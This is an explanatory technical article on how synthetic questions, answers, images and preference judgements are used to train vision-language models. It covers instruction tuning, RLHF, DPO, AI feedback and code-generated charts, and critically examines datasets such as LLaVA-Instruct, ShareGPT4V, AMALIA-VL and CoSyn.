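# Synthetic instruction and feedback data for training multimodal AI models at low cost

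## How multimodal models are trained, and why human feedback is expensive

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images, text and often video as input, and answers in text. Typical uses are reading documents, interpreting charts and operating software from screenshots. To train one, developers need examples of good answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Collecting either from people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly get both from other models, from programs, or from the model they are training. This material is usually called synthetic data, whether the machine-made part is the question, the answer, the image or the judgement.

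### The parts of a model and the order of training

Most VLMs have three parts. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network called the connector (or projector, or merger) converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and produces an answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this as

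$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the connector and $f$ the language model. The term $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the question in the language model's word vectors, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. In their system the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the connector 50 million and the language model 743 billion, so the parts that handle the image make up less than a thousandth of the total.

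The connector can be very simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open VLM LLaVA, used a single matrix to connect an existing encoder (CLIP) to an existing language model (Vicuna). The model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses a two-layer network that also compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. For video, the model receives a written timestamp before each group of frames. Some newer designs drop the separate encoder and feed every kind of input into one network, but An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, still find the encoder-based design dominant for image understanding.

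Developers usually follow the order in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). They pretrain the encoder, align the connector with the language model, tune the whole system on instructions, and then apply reinforcement learning. The Qwen team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens of image-caption pairs, visual knowledge and text recognition data. It then trained the whole model on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data, added another trillion with longer inputs, and finished pretraining with 100 billion tokens of very long documents and videos. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence, with an extra step in which the encoder and connector train together before the language model joins them.

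Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge of images and text, but it does not reliably make the model do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the model to do this, using supervised training on requests paired with good answers. For each pair, training raises the probability of the good answer, token by token, given the image and the request, so the model learns to imitate such answers.

VLMs trained by imitation are known to hallucinate, meaning that they make statements the image does not support. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which models were shown a photograph of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and asked the gender of the person riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. A version with additional human-annotated training data answered that the rider was a man. A third version,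 which also learned from human comparisons, did somewhat better. It noted that the motorcycle was parked at the roadside, but then discussed whether the rider might be a man or a woman, without quite stating that there was no rider.

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to imitation. Whoever writes the target answer doesn't know how much of the image the model can perceive, so the model learns to give confident detail even about parts it perceives poorly. The language model's prior knowledge also makes guessing easy, and a good guess can look identical to a correct reading of the image. When Lee and colleagues removed the images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about pictures and diagrams, their system still answered 42.3% correctly, compared with 56.8% with the images and about 12% for random guessing.

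### Learning from comparisons

Instruction tuning shows the model what to produce but not what to avoid. Human comparisons of answers can show it both, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which is two answers to the same request with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

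To learn from such pairs, developers need some link between choices and quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

From here on, $x$ stands for the whole request, including the image. $y_w$ is the chosen answer (w for winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (l for loser), and $\succ$ means "is preferable to". $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a request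 would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons measure only relative quality and cannot establish that either answer is good.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They typically take the instruction-tuned model, replace its output layer with one that yields a number, and adjust it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the human choices. The VLM then generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective is to maximise

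$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and sampled answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (with parameters $\theta$) and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a reward model is only trustworthy on answers that resemble the ones it learned from.

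This works, but it is cumbersome. A typical setup has to run the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and often a further model that estimates future reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of it. They started from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

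$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can practically compute $Z(x)$, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a request, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

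$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average now runs over the stored preference pairs. Each fraction compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability at the start of training. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor newly generated answers.

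For one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the two models are identical at the start, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. If, after some training, the logarithm is +2 for the chosen answer (about 7.4 times as probable as before) and −1 for the rejected one (about 0.37 times as probable), the margin is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. The pair's weight in the gradient is then proportional to $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$, down from 0.5 at the start. A pair in the wrong order by the same margin would have a weight of 0.57, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

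Two features of this loss matter a good deal for synthetic data. First, the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.554, even though the chosen answer would have become less probable. Second, the formula has no term for who made the choice or why, so a careful human label, a careless one and a label from another model all have the same effect.

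### What a human comparison takes

Sun and colleagues say they were the first to successfully adapt RLHF to a vision-language model, which they called LLaVA-RLHF. They took 10,000 LLaVA conversations that they had kept out of instruction tuning and had their tuned model regenerate the last reply at a temperature of 0.7, which is random enough for two samples to differ. An annotator saw the image, the conversation so far and two candidate replies, then chose the reply with fewer hallucinations about the image. If the replies tied, the annotator chose the one that was more helpful or less incorrect. The written instructions put honesty first and let helpfulness decide only when both replies were free of hallucination.

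An annotator comparing two replies has to read both in full and check each claim against the picture, including the objects, their colours, number and positions, and the small print on a sign. The annotator should prefer a dull but accurate reply to a fluent one that mentions a handbag that isn't in the picture, and so has to notice that error.

The whole collection cost only $3,000, but the labels alone did little to reduce hallucination. After ordinary RLHF with these labels, the smaller model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, rose from 86.3 to 93.4. Its score on MMHal-Bench, 96 questions that the team wrote to provoke hallucinations, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model writing longer replies, which the reward model scored highly, instead of more accurate ones. The MMHal-Bench score reached 2.1 only after they gave the reward model factual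 text to check against, such as existing captions of the image, and added penalties for wrong and overlong answers. That is a modest gain on a small test, and the $3,000 does not include the years of earlier human annotation it drew on.

Larger efforts need far more labour. RLHF typically takes at least tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). One label per pair may not be enough either, because people often disagree. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of Apple's preference data, mostly where the request was subjective, difficult or obscure. MultiPref, a text-only dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four separate judgements for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two of them by people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. That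 comes to nearly 42,000 judgements from 227 annotators.

Labels also become outdated as the model changes. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a request and chose between two sampled replies. As the model improved, its replies changed, and the developers had to collect new comparisons to keep the reward model accurate on the new replies. A team may therefore have to pay for more labels after the next round of training.

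Developers have looked for ways to get more labels from the same human effort. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a process in which an existing reward model first ranks several replies. Annotators start from that ranking, rate the replies on a five-point scale, and pick the one that would need the least editing. This saves time but probably makes the human labels less independent, since an annotator who starts from a machine's ranking needs a reason to depart from it.

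### Where a machine can replace the person

The idea of replacing human judgements with a model's came from work on text models. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without using human labels for harm. They had a model generate two replies to a harmful prompt, then asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which reply better followed a given principle. The principles came from a list of around ten, which the team called a constitution. They used the model's choices to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), then followed the rest of the RLHF procedure. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where AI feedback means a model's judgement used in place of a human annotator's. Humans still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

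Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants rated the one trained with AI feedback as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained with human feedback. This is decent evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback for text, but it only partly carries over to images. Text is the form a judge handles best, and it is all the judge needs to assess a text answer. To assess an answer about a photograph, the judge must also see the photograph correctly, and if it is itself a VLM, it may miss the empty motorcycle seat for the same reasons as the model it is judging.

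The judgement is only one of four things that a person may supply. The others are the request, the answer and the image:

- A model can write the request, though it may then ask about a rider who is not there.
- A stronger model, the teacher, can write the answer from which the model in training, the student, learns.
- A program can draw a chart from numbers it already holds, or an image generator can paint a scene to order.
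- A judge model can pick the better answer, or a program can compare the answer with a known correct one. In some methods nobody judges at all, because the developers damage a good answer on purpose and so know in advance which of the two is worse.

Each replacement removes a different human check. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, argues that automating more of the process does not in itself make the data better or more trustworthy. That depends on whether the data stays tied to its source and is independently verified. Many developers combine human and machine labour, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where verified human preferences guide a much larger volume of annotation by models.

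A single project can already fill all four places by machine. Lee and colleagues had the model Kimi-K3 write the questions and answers for 131,072 conversations about images from public collections, which they used in the supervised stage of training their 743-billion-parameter system. For the reinforcement learning stage, they rendered 16,384 competition-style maths problems as pictures, so that the system had to read the image to solve them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked out the reference answers, and a model judge checked whether each reply matched.

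## Instructions and answers written by other models

In early 2023, the public had no access to a vision-language model strong enough to write visual instruction data. The LLaVA team instead used a text-only version of GPT-4, describing each image in words and asking the model to write as though it were looking at the picture. By the end of that year, OpenAI had released GPT-4V, which accepts images, and other teams switched to it. Later teams put more of their effort into rewriting the teacher model's output and discarding much of it.

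### A writer that cannot see the image

LLaVA's images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that people had already annotated. Each photograph has five short captions and a list of boxes, which label objects and give the positions of their left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, explains that captions and boxes complement each other, and that GPT-4 could interpret both while the weaker ChatGPT handled box coordinates poorly.

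The prompt stated that GPT-4 was "seeing a single image" and instructed it to invent a conversation with a person curious about the photo. To limit guessing, the prompt allowed only questions with definite answers, about things clearly present in the image or clearly absent from it. A few hand-written examples preceded each request. According to *Visual Instruction Tuning*, these were the only human annotation in the data collection apart from COCO's existing captions and bounding boxes. Separate prompts were for long descriptions and for questions that needed reasoning. The resulting dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, has 158,000 items: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions.

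In one record the five captions describe people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. The boxes cover three people, a bicycle and these objects:

| Label | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car (the SUV) | 0.261 | 0.101 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| car | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.848 | 0.322 |
| car | 0.783 | 0.270 | 0.827 | 0.335 |
| car | 0.860 | 0.254 | 0.891 | 0.300 |
| suitcase | 0.100 | 0.497 | 0.173 | 0.579 |
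| suitcase | 0.758 | 0.413 | 0.845 | 0.690 |
| backpack | 0.755 | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.692 |
| backpack | 0.384 | 0.696 | 0.485 | 0.914 |

GPT-4 wrote all three kinds of item from this input. The conversation questions are about the type of vehicle in the image, where it is parked and what the people are doing. The captions contain those answers, so they are reliable. The reasoning question is about the challenges the people face, and the answer is about fitting the bags in without blocking the driver's view. This is sensible advice about loading a car, but it requires almost no information from the picture.

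The long description is less reliable, as the boxes alone show. GPT-4 placed one of the other cars behind the SUV and slightly to the left, but all three of those cars have boxes at the SUV's right edge or beyond it. It placed a suitcase "near the center of the parking area", though that suitcase's box is at the far left of the picture. It put one backpack near the left rear wheel, though neither the captions nor the boxes identify a wheel or indicate which way the SUV faces. The boxes for the other backpack and the other suitcase overlap by about 95%, so they are probably one bag that annotators labelled twice, but GPT-4 counted two. Anyone looking at the photograph could have seen whether there was one bag or two. The LLaVA team published this record to illustrate the method, not as an example of failure.

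Other teams looked for such errors. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) shows LLaVA-Instruct answers that are wrong about colour and location, which short captions often leave out. *ShareGPT4V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which human captions of a railway platform photograph disagree, with one annotator thinking the train was arriving and another that it was leaving. GPT-4 could not check the captions against the photograph, and wrote that people were waiting for a train to arrive when it was already there.

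Instruction tuning on all three kinds of data still raised LLaVA's score on 90 questions about COCO images from 21.5 to 85.1. Tuning on conversations alone raised it to 73.8. Adding descriptions and reasoning questions also improved its score on the conversational questions, from 76.5 to 83.1. Most likely the tuning mainly taught the model how to answer a request, which it could learn despite a few errors about where objects were in the images.

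The size of the gain calls for some caution because the 90 questions came from the same pipeline as the training data. The judge was also text-only GPT-4, which compared LLaVA's answers with a reference that GPT-4 had written from the captions and boxes, so it could detect an invented detail only if it conflicted with the text. On a harder set of 60 questions about 24 varied images with detailed human-written descriptions, LLaVA scored 67.3, still well ahead of the 38.1 scored by BLIP-2, an earlier VLM without this kind of tuning.

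To supply the missing detail, *SVIT* (2023) also gave the text-only model human descriptions of individual image regions, and it scaled the recipe to 4.2 million items. This helps only where human annotations already exist. A teacher model that takes images as input removes this dependence on human labour.

### Teachers that see the image

Wang and colleagues kept most of LLaVA's conversation prompt but sent GPT-4V the image itself. They also required questions that could not be answered accurately from a written description of the picture alone, a condition that a text-only model could never meet. Answers had to reject any false assumption in a question instead of making something up. In a second prompt, the team supplied bounding boxes, requested descriptions of particular objects, and told GPT-4V to reply "failed" if the task was too difficult. This simple filter depended on GPT-4V correctly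 identifying the tasks it could not do. The team obtained 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions from 110,000 images, and named the dataset LVIS-Instruct4V after the image collection, LVIS.

To measure the effect, they retrained LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, with LVIS-Instruct4V in place of LLaVA-Instruct, and then with both. The 13-billion-parameter version scored as follows:

| Test | LLaVA-Instruct | LVIS-Instruct4V | Both |
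|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, varied images | 70.7 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| MM-Vet, open questions | 35.4 | 40.2 | 37.4 |
| POPE, is an object present? | 85.9 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| VizWiz, questions from blind people | 53.6 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 71.6 | 69.0 | 70.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where the gains are large. In both tests GPT-4 grades free-form answers, so a student that has learned GPT-4V's style may get some credit for style. The other three tests have short or fixed answers, and the swap lowered those scores slightly. The drop on POPE is surprising because POPE tests for hallucinated objects, where one would expect a teacher that sees the image to help most. In the 7-billion-parameter model the POPE score fell further, from 85.9 to 84.0. Using both sets recovered most of the losses but lost most of the gain on the open questions. GPT-4V's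 data was richer than GPT-4's, but these results do not show that it made the student more accurate in general.

ShareGPT4V focused on descriptions, using GPT-4V to caption about 100,000 images. Each prompt combined a general instruction to describe objects, colours, positions and visible text with a specific instruction for the image's source. Prompts for landmarks included the landmark's name, so that GPT-4V would not describe the Eiffel Tower only as "a tall iron tower". GPT-4V was also asked to include only what it could determine confidently and to minimise aesthetic remarks. The captions average 942 characters, against 52 for COCO's human captions, and capture the text on signs noticeably better. They are still not especially restrained, and the one for the railway platform ends with a remark on the station's "inherent charm".

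GPT-4V was too expensive to caption a pretraining set, so Chen and colleagues trained their own captioner on the 100,000 examples and used it to describe 1.2 million images. This took the equivalent of about 44 days on one A100 graphics processor. Ten volunteers compared the two captioners on 100 images. They preferred GPT-4V in 38.2% of judgements and the new captioner in 35.3%, and rated the rest comparable. People can judge which caption reads better more easily than they can spot a wrong detail in a long one, so this is better evidence that the new captioner learned GPT-4V's style than that it learned GPT-4V's accuracy.

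The team's ablations, in which they changed one part of the training at a time, are more informative than most in this literature. Replacing 23,000 descriptions in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, 3.5% of the total, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 64.3 to 66.8. Using the 1.2 million captions in pretraining as well raised it to 68.8. In a separate experiment, they pretrained on the same 558,000 images with the same procedure and changed only the captions. The model scored 66.2 with short captions from BLIP, an older captioning model, and 68.3 with the long synthetic ones. Adding more captions helped up to about a million, after which scores levelled off.

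*ALLaVA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined description and questioning in a single request. GPT-4V first described the image in detail, then proposed five difficult questions, picked one at random and answered it, giving its reasoning. The description was meant to give the model something more explicit to work from when answering. GPT-4V wrote all the text for 469,000 web images. For about 195,000 images from Vision-FLAN, a collection of existing datasets, the team kept the human questions but replaced the human answers, which were often a single word. The two sets together contain 1.3 million captions and question-answer pairs.

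The team also checked answers by hand, which is rare in this line of work. On 100 Vision-FLAN questions, GPT-4V was right 78% of the time when it answered directly and 84% when it described the image first. The original human answers were right 88% of the time. With only 100 questions, a six-point gap could easily be chance, so describing the image first may help, but this test doesn't establish that. The team screened the images for quality and duplicates but did not report a filter for wrong answers. If the 84% rate held for all 194,000 regenerated Vision-FLAN answers, about 31,000 of them were wrong, and a model trained on them may well copy such mistakes.

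ALLaVA's benchmark results are uneven, as Wang and colleagues' were. One of its models uses the same small language model, Phi-2, as an open competitor called TinyLLaVA. On MLLM-Bench, which is graded by GPT-4V, ALLaVA scored 43.6 and TinyLLaVA 29.8. But on GQA, which tests short answers about objects and their relations, ALLaVA scored 48.8 and TinyLLaVA 62.1. The models differ in more than their training data, so the answers in ALLaVA's data are not the only possible cause of these gaps.

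### Rewriting questions to make them harder

Teachers tend to ask about the largest thing in the picture. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MMEvol*, tried to correct this by taking existing questions and making them more demanding over several rounds. They started with 163,000 items from LLaVA-Instruct, ShareGPT4V and some science and chart data. In each round a multimodal model rewrote every item in one of three ways, chosen at random:

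- It could ask about something less obvious. "How many people are there?" became a question about the number and colours of some flags in the distance.
- It could add reasoning steps, so that the answer had to combine several observations.
- It could change the format, for example from a plain question to some other kind of task.

The prompt supplied a caption and the positions of objects, and each record listed the objects, skills and visual steps involved. The team found that without these constraints, repeated rewriting drifted into simple restatements of the question or material unrelated to the image.

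After each round, a model judged whether the new version had improved and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. Any question answerable without the image got zero. Three rounds produced 447,000 items. A model trained on them beat one trained on the starting data by 3.1 percentage points on average over 13 tests. If the comparison used the whole evolved set, that set was 2.7 times as large as the starting data, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

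The filter's criteria favour length, sophisticated language, visual detail and varied formats, but do not include correctness. One published example shows why this could matter. The original question asked for the text on some signboards, and the answer listed four legible fragments and said the rest was not visible. The rewritten answer suggests that the unclear text on one sign "could be" the name of a shop that appears on another. The new version is more complex and marks its guess as a guess, but it teaches the student model to guess at text that the original answer rightly left out, which is close to the habit developers are trying to remove.

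Far stronger models have since replaced both the teachers and the students in all of these projects up to 2024. Most of the projects depended on a commercial teacher, whose provider could restrict how others used its output. *MAmmoTH-VL* (2024) avoided this dependence by rewriting instruction data at large scale with open models only. Open projects now commonly work this way, as a Portuguese model from 2026 illustrates.

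### Building a Portuguese model from generated data

European Portuguese has more than 10 million native speakers, but most Portuguese text on the web is Brazilian. General vision-language models therefore tend to answer in Brazilian Portuguese, and there was hardly any European Portuguese image data to correct this. In *AMALIA-VL*, Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) joined an existing Portuguese language model to an image encoder and generated much of the missing data.

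After the usual connector training, on 500,000 captioned images, they trained the whole model on a mix that they report as 4.7 million items, about 1.6 million of them from their own synthetic sets. The rest came largely from public datasets, some of which they translated with open models. The mix includes LLaVA-Instruct and MMEvol, so some of the output that a text-only GPT-4 produced in 2023 is still being used to train new models three years later.

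Their largest synthetic set, PT-VQA-Gen, is a good example of how much current pipelines discard. The team sorted 5 million images into 60 broad visual concepts and sampled 750,000 evenly, so that common subjects would not dominate. The rest of the process went like this:

1. The open model Gemma4-31B wrote questions and answers about each image. To vary them, the prompt gave it two of 36 "visual attention personas", each with a different idea of what to look at. This produced 4.8 million pairs.
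2. Word lists and a classifier removed Brazilian Portuguese, which left 3.6 million.
3. Gemma4-31B answered each question again with written-out reasoning. A smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, checked whether the new answer agreed with the original, and 1.9 million pairs passed.
4. Gemma4-E4B then tried every question itself. The team dropped the ones it got right as too easy and grouped the remainder by image into dialogues.

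The final training mix contains 543,000 items from this set. In nearly half of the cases that reached the third step, the checker marked the teacher as failing to reproduce its own answer. Discarding those pairs surely removed many errors, but it can't remove errors that the teacher makes consistently, such as misreading a dial the same way twice. The fourth step may even concentrate such errors. If the stored answer is wrong and the small model gives the right one, the two do not match, so the question counts as difficult and stays in.

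To depend less on any one teacher for captions, the team had several VLMs describe the same image, removed outliers with a similarity measure, and had the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B merge the three most dissimilar captions that remained. Another set covers Portuguese heritage and food, with material from Wikipedia and the national gastronomy registry. Gemma4-31B wrote step-by-step visual reasoning for the set's multiple-choice answers. The team kept questions that a text-only model could answer, which MMEvol's filter would have removed. Keeping them makes more sense in a set about culture, which is partly meant to teach facts, but it also gives the student some practice in answering without using the image.

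Generated data also fixed problems that only appeared during development. When someone asked in Portuguese what an English sign said, the model sometimes translated the word instead of copying it, turning "Boat" into "Barco". The team translated the questions in some of its text-reading data to create more such cases, and accuracy on its development tests rose significantly.

The last stage was DPO. Public multimodal preference data was scarce, so the team generated its own here too. AMALIA-VL wrote candidate answers and Gemma4-31B made small edits to improve them, which gave 32 candidates per request. Open reward models scored Portuguese answers inconsistently, so the team used a general VLM from the Qwen3 family as judge. They avoided Gemma because it might have favoured answers it had edited. They also added 100,000 public preference examples and a set of refusals to sexual requests. DPO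 raised the average over 18 tests only from 54.5 to 55.1, with the clearest gains on tests where the format of the answer mattered, such as text reading.

That final average is the highest of the fully open models compared with AMALIA-VL, meaning those that publish their vision data and use a fully open language model. The next best, Perception-LM-8B, averaged 47.6. Qwen3.5-9B, which publishes its weights but not its data, averaged 65.2. AMALIA-VL trails Qwen3.5-9B most on mathematics, where it scored 14.0 against 54.4. Glória-Silva and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long Portuguese reasoning in their data.

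The AMALIA-VL team describes captioning as the model's greatest strength. It scored around 50 on COCO captions, while no other model reached 37. However, the team marks COCO as a "held-in" test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model does on unfamiliar material. On the one captioning test without that mark, AMALIA-VL scored 10.7 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 13.5. All the tests were also machine translations. The project shows that a small group can build a usable model for a neglected language mostly without new human annotation, but it needed a supercomputing centre because the main training stage ran on 128 high-end graphics processors.

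### Asking people to describe images aloud

The Allen Institute for AI took nearly the opposite approach with Molmo, its family of open VLMs. For PixMo, the data behind the first Molmo models, it had people describe images aloud so that Molmo would not simply copy another VLM. People say more aloud than they would bother to type, and they can't easily paste in a chatbot's answer. The extra detail may matter most. People also wrote COCO's captions, but those are so short that GPT-4V's looked far better beside them. Some of the improvement that developers credit to a better writer may come from longer descriptions.

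A fair test would train the same model twice, once on spoken descriptions and once on synthetic descriptions of the same images. The closest available comparison is much less controlled. Glória-Silva and colleagues tested Molmo2-8B, a 2026 successor to Molmo, alongside LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a 2025 descendant of LLaVA. The vision data for both models is public. The tests were in Portuguese, which is not a target language for either model.

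| Test, in Portuguese | Molmo2-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU, college-level questions | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| AI2D, science diagrams | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| POPE, is an object present? | 87.2 | 86.4 |
| RealWorldQA, everyday scenes | 66.8 | 62.9 |
| ChartQA, charts | 43.5 | 74.2 |
| RefCOCO, locate an object with a box | 3.6 | 78.1 |
| Average of all 18 tests | 50.8 | 60.9 |

The LLaVA descendant's average is 10 points higher than Molmo2's, but the last two individual tests alone account for almost 6 of those points. RefCOCO scores are particularly sensitive to the format in which a model writes coordinates. Qwen3-VL scored 0.2 when told to use numbers between 0 and 1, and 88.3 when told to use numbers between 0 and 1000. Molmo2 did badly with both scales, so it may format its output in some other way, or it may be weak at locating objects. The two models are close on the first four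 tests in the table, with Molmo2 somewhat ahead on everyday scenes. These results don't suggest that avoiding another VLM's descriptions greatly harms or improves a model's general visual understanding.

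## Generated images, charts and documents with known answers

A teacher model that describes an existing photograph can misread it without anyone noticing. When a program draws the image, its code already contains the facts needed to answer questions about it. The code for a bar chart includes the height of every bar, so developers can identify the tallest one without a model interpreting the chart. They can use such answers as training targets and to compute rewards automatically in reinforcement learning.

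This method suits images that people normally make with software, such as charts, forms and web pages. For a street scene, developers need an image generator, and their only written record of what the image shows is the prompt, which the image may not match.

### Writing the chart before the question

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, describe a system called CoSyn that turns a short request, such as "book covers", into images with questions and answers. They write the process as

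$$P(I, T \mid q) = P_{\mathrm{LM}}(C \mid q) \cdot P(I \mid C) \cdot P_{\mathrm{LM}}(T \mid C)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $C$ the code, $I$ the image and $T$ the questions and answers. A language model writes the code, a computer runs it to draw the image, and a language model writes the questions from the code. Neither language model sees the image. In practice there are four stages:

1. **Topic.** The model receives a one-sentence persona, such as "a sci-fi novelist who likes alien worlds", and proposes topics for that person. Without personas, language models tend to repeat themselves.
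2. **Data.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the contents, with realistic names and numbers.
3. **Code.** The same model writes a program that draws them. CoSyn supports 11 drawing tools, including Matplotlib for charts, HTML for documents and LilyPond for sheet music.
4. **Questions.** A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the data and code and writes questions, each with an explanation and a short answer.

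To take an invented example, suppose the persona is a librarian and the topic is monthly loans. The data stage produces this table:

| Month | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books lent | 120 | 95 | 140 | 105 |

The code stage turns it into a chart:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
months = ["Jan", "Feb", "Mar", "Apr"]
loans = [120, 95, 140, 105]
bars = plt.bar(months, loans)
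plt.bar_label(bars)
plt.savefig("loans.png")
```

The last model uses the table and code to generate a question about how many more books the library lent in its busiest month than in its quietest. It also generates an explanation: March had 140 loans and February had 95, and 140 − 95 = 45. A program can check this answer by computing `max(loans) - min(loans)`, which also gives 45.

CoSyn's four stages don't include that check, so correct answers depend on GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic. Answers that only repeat a number from the table are therefore more reliable than answers that need a calculation.

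The code may also contain information that the image doesn't show. The `bar_label` line prints each number above its bar. Without that line, the code would still contain the number 95, but a person looking at the chart could only estimate it. CoSyn prompts a model to write questions that can be answered from the visible information, but the model isn't given the image. The text-only GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA's data also worked without images, though it had five captions instead of a complete record of the contents.

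A student model trained mostly on charts with printed numbers may learn to read the numbers and ignore the bars. *Chartography* (2026) reports that on ChartBench, an earlier benchmark, models did much worse on charts without printed numbers.

### How CoSyn compares with real data

Yang and colleagues generated 400,000 images in nine categories, with 2.7 million training items, for about $8,000. That is two cents an image. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as the first Molmo models. It had already learned from Molmo's human image descriptions, so even the version tuned only on CoSyn data had seen real images. They varied the data in the instruction stage:

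| Instruction data | Average of 7 tests | ChartQA, charts | DocVQA, documents | AI2D, science diagrams | TextVQA, text in photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million images from other academic datasets | 58.7 | 60.7 | 56.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| 400,000 CoSyn images | 70.5 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 68.6 | 63.6 |
| 138,000 images from the tests' own training sets | 75.9 | 77.4 | 87.4 | 91.3 | 81.1 |
| All three | 80.9 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 | 82.0 |

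The large gap between the first two rows is better evidence for varied over repetitive synthetic data than for synthetic over real images, because nearly half of the images in the first row are also charts drawn by programs. Those charts come from three older datasets, DVQA, FigureQA and PlotQA, and are much less varied than CoSyn's.

In the third row, the tests' own training data had about a third as many images as CoSyn but gave a higher average score, with much higher scores on science diagrams and text in photographs. CoSyn was slightly better on charts. Some of the benefit of the tests' own data probably comes from learning the expected answer format. For example, one of the team's models got no credit on DocVQA for "Tuesday to Thursday" because the stored answer was "T-Th".

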